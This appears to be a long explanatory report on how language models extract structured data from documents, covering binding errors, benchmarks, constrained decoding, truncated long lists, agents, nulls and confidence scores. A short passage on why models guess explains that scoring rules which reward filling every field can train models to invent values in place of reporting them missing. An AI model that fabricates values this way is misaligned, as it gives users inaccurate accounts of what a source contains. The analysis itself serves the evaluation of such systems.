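A record can be wrong even when every value in it is right. If a note mentions two drugs, a model can copy both doses accurately but attach each to the wrong drug. Researchers use the term "binding" for keeping related values together.

Suppose a trial of a heart drug reports its results separately for men and women and for two outcomes. Each result is a risk ratio, the risk with the drug divided by the risk without it.

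| | Heart attack | Dizziness |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.80 | 1.50 |
| Women | 0.90 | 1.20 |

A correct extraction has four records, each with a group, an outcome and a number. Four numbers can go into four records in 24 ways (4 × 3 × 2 × 1), and 23 of them are wrong. Six of the wrong arrangements have two numbers in the right place, eight have one, and nine have none. If the trial also reported each result at two time points, there would be eight numbers and 40,320 arrangements. A model can make many different errors, though it doesn't choose among the arrangements at random, because the table's headings rule out most of them.

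If the model swaps 0.80 and 1.50, the drug appears to raise men's risk of a heart attack by half. An evaluator who scores the groups, the outcomes and the numbers as three separate lists will find no missing or invented values, so F1 is 100%. Searching the article for each number wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because all four are there. If the evaluator scores whole records instead, F1 is 50%.

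### A test on 52 papers

*Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (Tan, D'Souza and Auer, November 2026) measured how much harder linked fields are to extract than single ones. The study used 52 papers on five topics: hotel energy use; body measurements and eye conditions; plant stress; carbon storage and biodiversity; and compassion and burnout. On average, each paper reports about 23 effect sizes, which are numbers that express how strongly two variables are related, such as correlations.

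The models were GPT-5.4, from March 2026, and four open models: Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M2.5. They received only the text of the papers and could not search or run code. Some questions were about the study's country, sample size and population. Others were about its variables, their units, the statistical method and the effect sizes. Both groups included questions about a single field and questions about several linked fields. A last set required one exact answer about all the papers on a topic, such as the median sample size or the number of distinct variables.

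Strict scoring accepted only answers that matched the reference exactly in meaning. Medium scoring also accepted more detailed answers, and lenient scoring accepted both more detailed and less detailed ones. The table gives F1 for the first four rows and the share of correct answers for the last two, averaged over all models and topics.

| Task | Strict | Medium | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study descriptors, single field | 53.4% | 65.5% | 78.2% |
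| Study descriptors, linked fields | 20.7% | 42.7% | 71.3% |
| Variables and methods, single field | 56.1% | 64.0% | 66.9% |
| Variables, methods and effects, linked fields | 35.8% | 42.5% | 47.2% |
| Exact answers about study descriptors | 39.0% | 39.0% | 39.0% |
| Exact answers about variables and effects | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Under medium scoring, scores on both kinds of question fall from about 65% to about 43% when fields have to be linked. For the study descriptors, linking is probably not the main reason for the drop. The models scored about 83% on country, 75% on sample size and 41% on population. All three linked questions include population, and their average score is no lower than the score for population alone.

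The effect of lenient scoring supports this explanation. A model may write "children" where the reference has "children aged 5–18 years", and the whole record fails under strict scoring even if the country and sample size are right. When such answers count as correct, linked descriptors score 71.3%, only seven points below single ones. A study of one population in one country also has few values that a model could link incorrectly. But lenient scoring isn't always appropriate, because a researcher comparing age groups can't use a record that just says "children".

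For variables and effects, lenient scoring raises the linked score only to 47.2%, so differences in detail explain little of the shortfall. Scores also fell as records included more fields. Under medium scoring, the models averaged about 57% on independent variables (the presumed influences) and 66% on dependent variables (the outcomes). They averaged 42% on pairs of the two, 39% on pairs with the statistical method, and 30% on complete records that also had the conditions and the effect size. Some of this decline would occur even if the models never linked values incorrectly, because one wrong field makes the whole record wrong, as it did with the insurance claims. Measuring how often linking itself fails requires examining the incorrect records.

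### Four kinds of wrong record

Tan and D'Souza (2026) did this earlier with the same papers in *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, using GPT-5.2 and the open model Qwen3-VL. They describe four kinds of error.

In 688 of 4,430 wrong records (15.5%), the models paired the right variables but swapped the independent and dependent ones. For example, a study might test whether compassion predicts burnout, while the record has burnout predicting compassion. This happened even when a table's headings labelled the predictor and the outcome. A swap doesn't affect a simple correlation, which is the same in both directions, but it usually makes a regression result wrong.

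The models also mixed values from different analyses. When they read one paper at a time, 518 of 2,403 wrong records (21.6%) had a correct pair of variables but took the method, the effect size or the conditions from an unrelated analysis. Papers that reuse the same variables in several tables caused most of these errors. For instance, a paper might report the link between compassion and burnout once for all staff and again after adjusting for age.

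A third problem was that models merged separate results. Recall averaged 45% in papers with up to five complete records and 32% in papers with more than 30. Tan and D'Souza attribute the difference to merging, though a model that cuts long lists short would produce the same pattern. They also name misattributed numbers as an error type but don't count them separately. Some must be among the drifted values, which include effect sizes.

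Their counts don't establish their conclusion that the main failures are of structure rather than recognition. About 15% of the wrong records in the first group were simple swaps, and 22% in the second had drifted. The two groups overlap, so the percentages can't be added. The counts also miss some linking errors, such as pairing a predictor with the outcome of a different predictor, so linking caused at least a fifth of the wrong records in the second group and perhaps many more.

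The claim that the models extracted complete records with "near-zero reliability" is also doubtful. The paper reports an F1 of 0.00 for complete records, which means that no record was correct and is incompatible with a recall of 32% to 45%. Either the two figures come from different matching rules or one is a mistake. The later study's 30% is a better guide, and in that study GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 reached about 45% when given the papers one at a time.

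### Why exact totals fail

For the questions with one exact answer, Tan and colleagues had the models output the values from each paper, then a combined list, then the answer. For study descriptors, the combined lists had an F1 of 80%, but only 39% of the answers were right. For variables and effects, the lists had an F1 of 51%, and 2.3% of the answers were right.

A list can be nearly complete and still give a badly wrong total. The nine papers on eye conditions cover 1,391,776 participants, and a single study accounts for 1,323,052 of them. A model that misses only that study still has 89% recall on sample sizes, but the average drops from about 155,000 to 8,600. The median is much more robust. It is 5,417 for all nine papers and would be at least 2,800 without the largest.

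Counts of distinct variables are also fragile because they must match the reference answer exactly. For the papers on hotels, that answer is 126, so 125 is marked wrong just as 12 is. The count also depends on whether two similar terms, such as "floor area" and "gross floor area", name the same variable, so a second person could easily arrive at a different number. The 2.3% is a good reason not to trust an exact count from these models, but it doesn't show how far off their answers were.

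Giving the models one paper at a time and combining the results afterwards raised F1 on linked variables, methods and effects from 38.1% to 48.3%. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, gained the most, from 20.3% to 42.6%, while GPT-5.4 rose from 44.7% to 51.9%. Most users can adopt this easily, since it only requires more calls with shorter inputs.

It did not fix the exact answers. Answers about variables and effects went from 2.2% to 2.7% correct, and answers about study descriptors fell from 45.0% to 33.3%. Nearly all of that fall came from one question, the number of different countries, where accuracy dropped from 68% to 16%. One possible reason is that a model reading each paper separately writes "USA" for one and "United States" for another, then fails to merge them.

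### One annotator, a model as judge, and no code

The first author, a doctoral student in computer science, produced all the reference answers and later checked every paper a second time. Nobody measured how often another person would have agreed. The reference answers for the same 52 papers also changed between the two studies, from 1,147 effect sizes to 1,178, and the number of effect sizes on compassion and burnout rose from 137 to 153. A model that found all 153 would have seemed to invent 16 of them if scored against the earlier answers. These problems make the absolute scores uncertain but matter less for comparisons between models.

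The researchers used another language model to check whether each extracted value matched the reference. To test it, two people independently judged 100 of the same comparisons. They agreed on 93, and the model's verdict matched theirs on 85% of those. The sample contained equal numbers of each verdict, so the error rate on typical answers may differ. The model's mistakes matter most for long records, because every field has to pass. They can't have caused the failures on counts, averages and medians, because the researchers checked those for exact equality.

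A stronger objection to the scores for exact answers is that the models weren't allowed to run code, since few people today would have a language model add up numbers unaided. The results for sample sizes suggest how much code could help. The models got the average right 22% of the time and the median 42% of the time, although both are calculated from the same sample sizes. Part of the gap comes from arithmetic errors, which code would fix. The rest arises because one wrong sample size always changes the average but often doesn't change the median.

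Code would help much less with variables and effects. The combined lists had an F1 of 51%, with so many entries missing or wrong that even correct arithmetic would have produced wrong totals. Tan and colleagues present their results as a lower bound on what a system with tools could achieve. No one has published a rerun of their test with tools or on the stronger models released since the spring.

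### Systems with tools

The best recent results on linked records come from *MetaRigor* (Xie, Li and colleagues, November 2026), a study of systems that carry out meta-analyses, which combine the results of many trials. The extraction test used ten published reviews with 195 reported results. A result counted as correct only if all its numbers were right, usually the numbers of events and patients in both groups. The researchers built one of the systems, also called MetaRigor. OpenHands CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI are general-purpose agents that can run code, and the other two systems are specialised for meta-analysis.

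| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaRigor | 85.4% | 87.2% | 86.3% |
| Codex CLI | 84.6% | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| OpenHands CLI | 78.2% | 71.8% | 74.9% |
| meta-pipe | 76.7% | 40.5% | 53.0% |
| Manalyzer | 98.4% | 32.3% | 48.7% |

MetaRigor got five more results right than Codex, out of 195. Both did about twice as well as the models that Tan and colleagues tested, but they had an easier task. Xie and colleagues gave every system a list of results to look for, specifying the comparison, population, outcome and time point for each. The systems therefore had to find the right numbers but didn't have to work out which combinations the paper reports. Clinical trials also tend to present their results in a more standard form than studies of hotels or plants.

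Even with such a list, a system can put correct numbers in the wrong place. One entry was for deaths within 90 days in SELECT2, a trial of clot removal after large strokes. OpenHands returned 42 of 178 patients in the procedure group and 44 of 174 in the other, which are the deaths in hospital. The right figures were 68 of 177 and 71 of 171. The risk ratio is 0.93 in both cases, so checking it would not have caught the error. But the error lowers the death rate in the procedure group from 38% to about 24%. *meta-pipe* (2026) lists similar failures of its own pipeline, including taking numbers from the wrong table and confusing all the patients assigned to a treatment with those who completed it as planned.

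*EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) also builds much of the linking into its schema. Its table on prostate cancer trials has 133 columns, and each column's definition specifies the treatment group, population, time point and unit. The open model Qwen3.6-27B filled the cells with 89.0% accuracy in a single pass without tools. A multi-agent system that ran on the same model and could search the document reached 91.7%, so the tools added less than three points. Both figures overstate how well the systems extract values, because cells correctly left empty count towards accuracy, and two of the agents each left about 48% of cells empty.

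Tools gave no consistent benefit where the models had to work out the records for themselves. Lu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?*, used 90 papers on intercropping, the practice of growing two crops together. Each record had 42 fields and had to combine the yields of the mixed plot with those of each crop grown alone under comparable conditions. The main measure, the land-equivalent ratio, shows why the match matters:

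ratio = (yield of crop 1 mixed / yield of crop 1 alone) + (yield of crop 2 mixed / yield of crop 2 alone)

Suppose the two crops yield 2 and 3 tonnes in the mixed plot, and 4 and 5 tonnes when grown alone. The ratio is 2/4 + 3/5 = 1.1, so mixing uses the land better. If a model instead takes the yields of 5 and 6 tonnes that the same paper reports for the crops grown alone with more fertiliser, the ratio is 2/5 + 3/6 = 0.9, and mixing looks worse.

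Lu and colleagues compared a single prompt with a two-step workflow and with a team of agents that had tools for finding and labelling evidence. The single prompt scored highest for all six open models, with a best F1 of 0.577 on a scale that gives partial credit for similar values. Some of its lead arose because the other approaches returned nothing for more papers. On papers where all three returned something, the single prompt still scored highest for four of the six models. Lu and colleagues also examined eight papers more closely and found that the agents had produced eight records for a paper with three and 15 for a paper with two. The agents had carried mistakes from a first draft into later steps.

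High scores on linked records have therefore come mainly from tests that specify the combinations in advance. These studies used different papers and models, so they can't show how much of the difference is due to specifying the combinations, but users who know which values they want can do the same. A schema for the heart drug trial can have a field called "risk ratio for heart attack in men" instead of asking for groups, outcomes and risk ratios, so the model has one number to find for each field. This doesn't work for papers like the 52 that Tan and colleagues chose, because nobody knows before reading them which variables they connect or how many results they report.

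## Long documents, long lists and large schemas

An extraction task can be large because the document is long, there are many items to list, or the schema has many fields. A 300-page contract may need only a dozen values, while a three-page table may need hundreds. A paper that reports 30 results needs a longer output than one that reports three, and long outputs fail in ways that short ones don't.

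In a long document, the main risk is choosing the wrong mention. A patient's full chart may list metoprolol at 25, 50 and 100 mg in different years, and a model asked for the current dose can return an outdated one. With a long list, the usual error is stopping early. The output might contain only the first 400 of 1,000 rows, with no sign that the rest are missing. A large schema makes the output long and complicated, and one misplaced comma can prevent the receiving program from reading any of it.

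Two unrelated benchmarks from 2026, both called *ExtractBench*, measure these effects. Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues at Contextual AI published one in February, and Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues at LlamaIndex published the other in July. Both companies sell tools for working with documents, and Zhang and colleagues rank their own company's product first.

### Valid output and correct output

Ferguson and colleagues gave 35 PDFs to each of six models from 2025, sending each PDF with its schema in a single call. Of the 210 outputs, 107 (51%) were valid, meaning that a program could read them and they fitted the schema.

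| Documents | Average pages | Schema fields | Tokens in a correct output | Valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit agreements | 137 | 13 | 900 | 40 of 60 |
| Sports results | 3 | 12 | 3,400 | 27 of 30 |
| CVs | 3 | 31 | 3,200 | 26 of 42 |
| Research papers | 42 | 16 | 25,400 | 14 of 36 |
| Company filings | 60 | 369 | 24,400 | 0 of 42 |

The credit agreements were the longest documents but needed the shortest outputs. All 20 failures on them came from the two Claude models, whose provider refused PDFs of more than 100 pages. The other four models always returned valid output and got 81% to 87% of the fields right. The research papers had almost as few fields, but some listed over 100 references, and only 39% of the outputs were valid.

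The zero for company filings overstates the failure. In 20 of the 42 attempts, the recorded error was a comma before a closing bracket, which standard JSON forbids and a few lines of code can remove. Another 19 replies were empty. Ferguson and colleagues didn't repair and score the outputs with stray commas, so the accuracy of those outputs is unclear. No one seems to have published a rerun of the test on newer models.

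Valid outputs were often wrong. For sports results, 90% of outputs were valid but only 12.5% of fields passed, partly because a whole list of athletes counts as one field. Ferguson and colleagues report 72.9% accuracy within valid outputs, but by their own counts it is 45%, since 844 of the 1,874 schema fields covered by the 107 valid outputs passed. The higher figure may credit individual values inside lists, although they define it as the ordinary pass rate restricted to valid outputs. Both figures leave out the company filings, where every output failed.

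### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding prevents broken formats by limiting which tokens a model can choose.

1. Before the model starts, software converts the schema into rules about what may follow what.
2. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, as usual.
3. The software sets a token's probability to zero if choosing it would make a valid output impossible.
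4. It rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 100% and picks a token.
5. The model and the software repeat steps 2 to 4 until the output is complete.

A half-written output is never valid JSON, so the software can't just check at each step whether the text is valid. *ChopChop* (2025) defines the method as ensuring that the text so far can always be completed into valid output.

Suppose a model is extracting data from the invented note and has reached the field for the patient's own heart attack, where the schema permits "yes", "no" or null. The probabilities are made up.

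| Next token | Model's probability | After the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| yes | 40% | 62% |
| Father | 35% | 0% |
| null | 15% | 23% |
| no | 10% | 15% |

The output is now certain to be valid, but the most likely answer is still wrong. The constraint raised the probabilities of the correct null and the false "yes" by the same factor. It also blocked "Father had MI", which a human reader would have understood.

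*Constrained Decoding* (2026) contains a proof that the constraint can't make the correct answer less likely, provided that the format permits that answer. If Z is the total probability of the permitted tokens at a given step, then over T steps:

P(correct, constrained) = P(correct, unconstrained) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Z is never greater than 1, so dividing by it can't lower the probability. In the example, the probability of null rises from 0.15 to 0.15 / 0.65 = 0.23. If the schema permitted only "yes" and "no", the probability of null would be zero and the proof wouldn't apply.

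Experiments on small models fit this account. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026), constrained decoding fixed the format for all five models, and a constrained model with 1 billion parameters did better than an unconstrained one with 3 billion. The constraint didn't help when a model had misunderstood the instruction. In *LLMStructBench*, Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026) tested 22 models on short synthetic work e-mails and found that the prompting strategies that secured a valid structure also increased the number of wrong values. Some of that increase may come from how errors were counted, since an unreadable output contains no values to mark as wrong.

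The guarantee also depends on the software that enforces it. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2026) presents a computer-checked proof that one algorithm for enforcing it is correct, and cites bugs in earlier peer-reviewed systems as the reason such a proof is needed.

Providers may also reject a schema that is too complicated for their constrained mode. When Ferguson and colleagues repeated their test with these modes on, the number of valid outputs fell from 107 to 77. All three providers rejected the schema for CVs, which accounts for 26 of the 30 lost outputs.

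Ferguson and colleagues suspect that the constraint also distracts models from the document, because GPT-5's pass rate on credit agreements fell from 87% to 70%. This is weak evidence, because two failed documents out of ten would cause the same drop, and the pass rates of the other three models that could read the agreements changed by less than four points. On research papers, GPT-5.2's pass rate rose from 6% to 51%.

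A single call can sometimes handle a large schema. Zhang and colleagues' tests included 18 tax returns with more than 1,300 fields each. Qwen3.6 35B, an open model that they ran themselves with constrained decoding, returned an output for every one. Its F1 was 87.8% across all 35 documents with more than 150 fields, though correct nulls for blank fields inflate that score. Gemini 3.5 Flash, called through Google's service, returned no output for any of the 35, even those with 152 fields.

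### Lists that stop early

Zhang and colleagues tested 14 systems on 370 business documents. The table shows F1 by length for two models used in single calls, two coding agents and LlamaIndex's own product. A coding agent is a model that can open files, write and run programs, and revise its answer.

| System | Up to 10 pages | 11 to 50 pages | Over 50 pages | Average cost per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
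| GPT-5.4 Nano, single call | 77.4% | 76.4% | 35.8% | 0.2¢ |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, single call | 87.9% | 69.8% | 27.9% | 1.0¢ |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 90.1% | 79.2% | 88.1% | 16.2¢ |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 95.7% | 91.2% | 78.9% | 27.8¢ |
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 96.6% | 93.3% | 94.4% | 8.1¢ |

Codex scored 93.6% across documents of all lengths. Only 20 documents had more than 50 pages, so the figures for them are rough, but the drop for single calls is too large to be due to chance.

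On the long documents, Gemini's precision was 83.7% but its recall was only 26.5%, so it missed nearly three quarters of the values, even though the prompt told it to list every row and not to collapse any. On tables of more than 1,000 rows, its F1 was 1.5%. It scored 87.9% on documents, typically about 25 pages long, where it had to find only a few facts. Long lists therefore seem to reduce accuracy more than long documents do, although the documents with few facts were also shorter.

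Part of the explanation is that a model can produce only a limited amount of text in one call. The longest list in the benchmark has 26,725 rows, which would take over a million tokens at 40 tokens a row. In *When Do Agents Help?* (2026), which matched ancient Pāli texts with their English translations, one request used up its whole allowance of 65,536 tokens. At 40 tokens a row, that allowance would hold only about 1,600 rows of the benchmark's list.

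Stronger models also drop rows. *LongExtractionBench* (micro1, 2026) tested three of them in single calls, at their highest reasoning settings, on 225 documents averaging 358 pages.

| Model | Documents completed | Recall on those | Recall if the rest count as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 198 | 52.7% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 116 | 70.7% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 112 | 48.6% | 24% |

GPT-5.5 failed only when the document and schema exceeded its input limit. Claude and Gemini failed mostly because they reached their output limits, and Gemini's provider also rejected 32 requests. Precision was at least 92% for all three, so spot checks of the returned rows wouldn't reveal how many rows were missing.

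Reducto, a company that sells extraction software, commissioned this test, wrote much of the method and came first with 99.6% recall. Vendors' tests disagree sharply about rival products. Another vendor, Extend, came first with 99% in its own test, but its product scored 51% on the long documents in Zhang and colleagues' test and had 93% recall on the documents it completed in the test Reducto commissioned. The tests used different documents and scoring, but even the ranking of the products changes from one test to another. The tests agree better about general-purpose models. Extend also found that many systems perform similarly on lists of up to about 200 rows but differ on longer ones.

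### Are these limits of the model or of the single call?

If the single call is the problem, the same model should do much better when it can work in steps. On Zhang and colleagues' documents, GPT-5.5 scored 88.7% in a single call, at 6.9 cents a page, and 93.6% as part of Codex, at 27.8 cents. These averages are a poor measure of the gain on long documents, because only 20 of the 370 documents were long. Even a 50-point gain on those would have raised the average by less than three points.

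Claude gained far more, from 30.1% for Claude Opus in single calls to 87.1% for Claude Code with Opus 4.8. Two smaller Claude models scored about the same as Opus in single calls, at 29.9% and 31.5%. The largest model should have done better than the smallest if ability had been the limit, so the service was probably refusing most of the documents. A service's page limit can also change quickly. Claude's provider refused PDFs of over 100 pages in the February test, but the limit was 600 by the time of micro1's test.

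Coding agents can avoid the output limit by writing a short program that copies thousands of rows from the document's text into a file, instead of generating each row. Zhang and colleagues recommended this in their prompt for large, regular tables.

List length hardly affects an agent's accuracy when the list is plain. In *LongListBench*, Fedoruk, Shchoholiev and Mehta tested four agents on 32 synthetic insurance and trucking documents with 29,599 records. The agents ran on models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. They got 99.3% to 99.5% of the records exactly right on plain lists, which averaged about 1,600 records. They got only 68% to 79% right where tables were irregular or a record's values were in different sections, even though those lists were shorter on average.

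Even so, no agent got more than seven of the 32 lists completely right. At 99.5% accuracy, a list of 1,600 records still has about eight incorrect records.

Micro1's test also suggests that relying on a single call isn't the only cause of low recall. On the 61 documents that every system completed, most of them short or easy, the three general-purpose models had recall of only 73% to 78%, even though they had room to finish. *When Do Agents Help?* cites research finding that the length a model can write reliably depends on the lengths it saw in training, so a model can stop well before it reaches the provider's limit. Splitting the work gets around this weakness, though the model still has it.

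### Splitting the work and what it costs

The simplest way to split the work is to cut the document into chunks and extract from each one separately. *Indexing Long Documents for LLM-Based Analysis* (2026) describes a system that uses chunks of about 30,000 characters. Neighbouring chunks share 2,000 characters, so that a passage at the edge of one appears whole in the next. The model fills the same schema from each chunk, and a program merges the results. If a field has different values in two chunks, the program keeps both.

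A document of 500,000 characters would need about 18 calls. Each call repeats the schema, which adds little text for 13 fields but a lot for 1,300. The alternative is to divide the schema into groups of fields, but then the model has to read the whole document once for each group.

Splitting a document into chunks introduces its own errors. *HERMES* (2026), a system for extracting data from very long geoscience documents, first lists the things a document describes and then looks for their properties, so anything it leaves off the list is also missing from the final output. It can also lose the second half of a description that is split between chunks. If a patient's chart is cut between "Started metoprolol 25 mg" and "stopped two weeks later", the later chunk doesn't show which drug the patient stopped. Overlapping the chunks helps only when both passages are close to the cut.

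An agent can choose where to look and what to reread, but it costs more. On documents over 50 pages long, Codex cost 4.3 cents a page and Claude Code 3.4 cents, compared with 0.24 cents for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The two agents extracted most of the rows that Gemini left out.

An agent is much harder to justify on short documents. Codex cost 35.8 cents a page on these because it has to inspect the file and check its work whatever the document's length. Its F1 was 95.7%, compared with 93.1% for a single call to Qwen3.6 35B.

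### The newest agents

Recent agents usually find the right pages in long documents. *The Last Mile of Coding Agents for Long-Document Tasks* (Lin, Low and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models as agents on public clinical trial plans with a median length of 122 pages. Most of the researchers work for Medidata, which makes clinical trial software. With one exception, the seven strongest agents opened at least 85% of the necessary pages on every task.

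The agents' errors came mostly from reading and copying. The best F1 for the rules on who may join a trial was 87.8%. In 167 cases an agent copied a rule almost word for word but changed a comparison sign, and in 308 it changed a number. One agent turned "at least 100 metres" into "more than 100 metres", which misclassifies a patient at exactly 100 metres. If these counts cover all nine agents, they amount to only about 1.3% of the rules, but such errors are hard to spot.

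Newer models have improved quickly on some of this work. On tables that show which tests a patient has at which visit, Claude Opus's score rose from 54.7% with the February 2026 version to 86.0% with the July version. No later model in the study scored above 86.8%. More expensive agents weren't reliably better. On eligibility rules, the seven strongest agents scored within 1.4 points of one another, though they cost from $0.40 to $1.35 per document.

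Lin and colleagues gave a weaker open model, Qwen3.8-27B, written guidance for each task, then had a fresh session compare the model's draft with the source and report errors for the model to correct. This check raised the model's F1 on the rules from 72.2% to 82.3%.

In *ExtractBench Pro* (2026), also from LlamaIndex, Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested still newer agents in November. They designed 100 synthetic documents to be hard for current systems, and made them harder when trial runs went too well. The results therefore don't show how often these agents fail on ordinary documents.

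| System | F1 | Documents entirely right | Cost per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5.5 | 93.1% | 61 of 100 | 41¢ |
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | 59 of 100 | 95¢ |
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus Max | 92.7% | 56 of 100 | 37¢ |

At these rates, processing a document of average length (26 pages) would cost about $11 with Opus 5.5 and $25 with GPT-6 Astra. The agents could also be slow. With a limit of 30 minutes per document instead of three hours, Opus 5.5 would have got 51 documents entirely right instead of 61. The test excluded single calls because of their limits on input and output, so it doesn't show how the newest models would do without an agent's tools.

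Many of the remaining errors came from misapplied rules. In one report on investment holdings, under a note on page 2, a later amendment of a certain type completely replaces the earlier tables. A system that missed the note would get 308 of 3,986 values wrong, even though it had copied each one accurately from a real table. In a broadcasting report with 35 fields, missing the cap on a single row would make 21 of the totals wrong.

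The three systems in the table failed on different documents, and for 84 of the 100 documents, at least one system's output was entirely correct. But someone who ran all three would still have to work out which output to trust when they disagreed.

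## Missing answers, doubtful answers and how errors are caught

A null in an extracted table may be correct, or the model may have missed a value. Suppose a clinic extracts allergies from three patients' notes. The first note contains the words "no known allergies", so the correct answer is "none". The second is the invented note about metoprolol, which doesn't mention allergies, so the correct answer is null. The third records a penicillin allergy near the end, but the model misses it and also returns null. If the clinic stores all three answers as "no", its table shows three patients without allergies, although only the first patient's note supports that. A doctor who relied on the table could give penicillin to the third patient.

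Storing nulls as "no" also distorts statistics. Suppose 100 of 1,000 notes state that the patient has had a heart attack, 300 state that the patient has not, and 600, like the invented note, leave the question open. A model misses 10 of the 100 heart attacks and makes no other mistake.

| How the answers are stored | Yes | No | Null |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null kept separate | 90 | 300 | 610 |
| Every null stored as "no" | 90 | 910 | 0 |

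If every null is stored as "no", 9% of the patients appear to have had a heart attack. The notes show that at least 10% have, and the true share could be as high as 70%, because nobody knows whether the 600 patients have had one.

Even when null is kept separate, the ten omissions among the 610 nulls look exactly like the 600 correct ones. Adding an "overlooked" option to the schema wouldn't help, because the model would have to detect an omission to label it. Finding the omissions requires going back to the notes.

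A technical failure can also produce a blank. *A Multi-Layer Reference-Free Completeness Framework for Retrieval Tuning in ESG KPI Extraction* (2026), which deals with companies' sustainability figures, counts an answer as missing if it begins with a software error message or matches one of 20 refusal patterns, such as "I cannot find". A pipeline without such a rule might store the error message as a value.

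### How often models omit and invent values

Models usually omit values more often than they invent them. Simmons and colleagues checked Llama 3 70B's extraction of 173 values from public health studies and found that 4.6% were missing and 1.2% were invented. Oami and colleagues sorted the errors that GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro made when extracting the outcomes of clinical studies. Depending on the model, 73% to 93% were omissions and 4% to 10% were fabrications. All four models date from 2024.

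The 1.2% rate of invented values is low partly because Simmons and colleagues counted a value as invented only if it appeared nowhere in the article. Another 21% of the values had major errors. The reviewers noticed, for example, that the model sometimes gave the date on which an article was submitted or accepted instead of the study period. A date like that wouldn't count as invented because it appears in the article, even though the text doesn't support it as the answer.

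How often a model invents answers also depends on how many fields should be null. If a model fills in one in ten of the fields it should leave empty, 0.5% of all its answers will be invented when 5% of the fields should be null, and 6% when 60% should be. A test in which nearly every field has an answer therefore reveals little about how often a model invents them. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* describes an evaluation in which 5.2% of outcome data were false because the model had made up values instead of reporting them as missing.

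Models also omit information more often than they invent it when writing clinical notes, a different task from extraction. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study of 12,999 sentences in which clinicians found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. They judged 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment.

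Newer models often return too much. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) asked seven 2026 models for measurements of how strongly calcium binds to a heart protein. GPT-5.5 found 99.5% of the expected results but added 2.7 other entries for each one. These entries came from the articles but didn't answer the question, so a researcher would have to remove them by hand.

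### Why models guess

A scoring rule can make guessing the best strategy. Suppose a correct value scores 1 point and a wrong value or a null scores 0. A model that is only 20% sure of a dose earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by returning null, so it should always guess. Developers train models partly by rewarding answers that score well, so training under such a rule teaches them to fill in every field. This may be one reason the model in the cardiac registry study declined to answer only 1% of the time.

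A penalty for wrong values changes when a model should guess. If a wrong value loses k points and a null still scores 0, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above k / (1 + k). The model should therefore guess only when it is more than 50% sure if the penalty is 1 point, and more than 90% sure if the penalty is 9 points.

Giving credit for correct nulls has a more limited effect. In LlamaIndex's *ExtractBench*, a null counts as correct if the document has no value for the field, and an invented value lowers both precision and recall. This discourages a model from making up allergies. But if a note gives a dose and the model can't tell whether it is 25 or 50 mg, a null scores the same as a wrong dose, so guessing can't lower the score. To identify doubtful values, a user could add an option such as "unclear" to the schema and give partial credit for it.

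Instructions can also reduce guessing. In *Critical Assessment of Large Language Models' (ChatGPT) Performance in Data Extraction*, Mahmoudi, Chang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 in early 2024 to identify the type of model used in each of ten COVID-19 papers. They rewrote the prompt six times, telling GPT-4 to answer "unspecified" if the paper didn't name the type, and later telling it not to infer the type. With the last version, GPT-4 got all ten right, but they had refined the prompt on those same ten papers.

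A model's error rate on quiz questions is a poor guide to how often it will invent values when extracting data from a text. When a model answers a quiz question from memory, it has no document to check, so declining to answer means it doesn't know the fact. In extraction, the document is in the prompt, and the correct answer may be that the document doesn't contain the value.

Memory can still interfere with extraction. *Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows* (2026) describes a small model that extracted data from materials science papers. The model sometimes gave the well-known atomic spacing of penta-graphene for papers about other materials. Such a value looks plausible to an expert because it is correct for a different material.

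### Confidence scores

A confidence score is meant to show how likely an extracted value is to be right, so that a program can accept high-scoring values and send the rest to a person. The score may come from the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens, a rating of its confidence that the model generates when prompted, or how often repeated runs return the same value.

A score is calibrated if it matches the actual success rate, so that 90% of the values with a score of 0.9 are right. To be useful for deciding which values to check, a score also has to be higher for right values than for wrong ones. If a model is right 90% of the time and gives every value a score of 0.9, its scores are perfectly calibrated but don't help separate right values from wrong ones.

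The made-up example below shows the trade-off between error and coverage, which is the share of values accepted. A model has extracted 1,000 values, and 100 of them are wrong.

| Minimum score | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Error rate | Sent to a person | Already right among those sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 850 | 51 | 6% | 150 | 101 |
| 0.90 | 700 | 21 | 3% | 300 | 221 |
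| 0.99 | 400 | 4 | 1% | 600 | 504 |

Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.99 keeps 17 more errors out of the database, but a person has to check another 300 values to find them. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error would do. The threshold can't catch values that the model never extracted.

Simple confidence scores can be poor at separating right values from wrong ones. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) tested three on invoice fields extracted by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which got about 26% of the fields wrong. A randomly chosen right value scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 70.5% of the time with average token probability, 69.2% with the model's stated confidence, and 74.4% with agreement across five runs, compared with 50% by chance.

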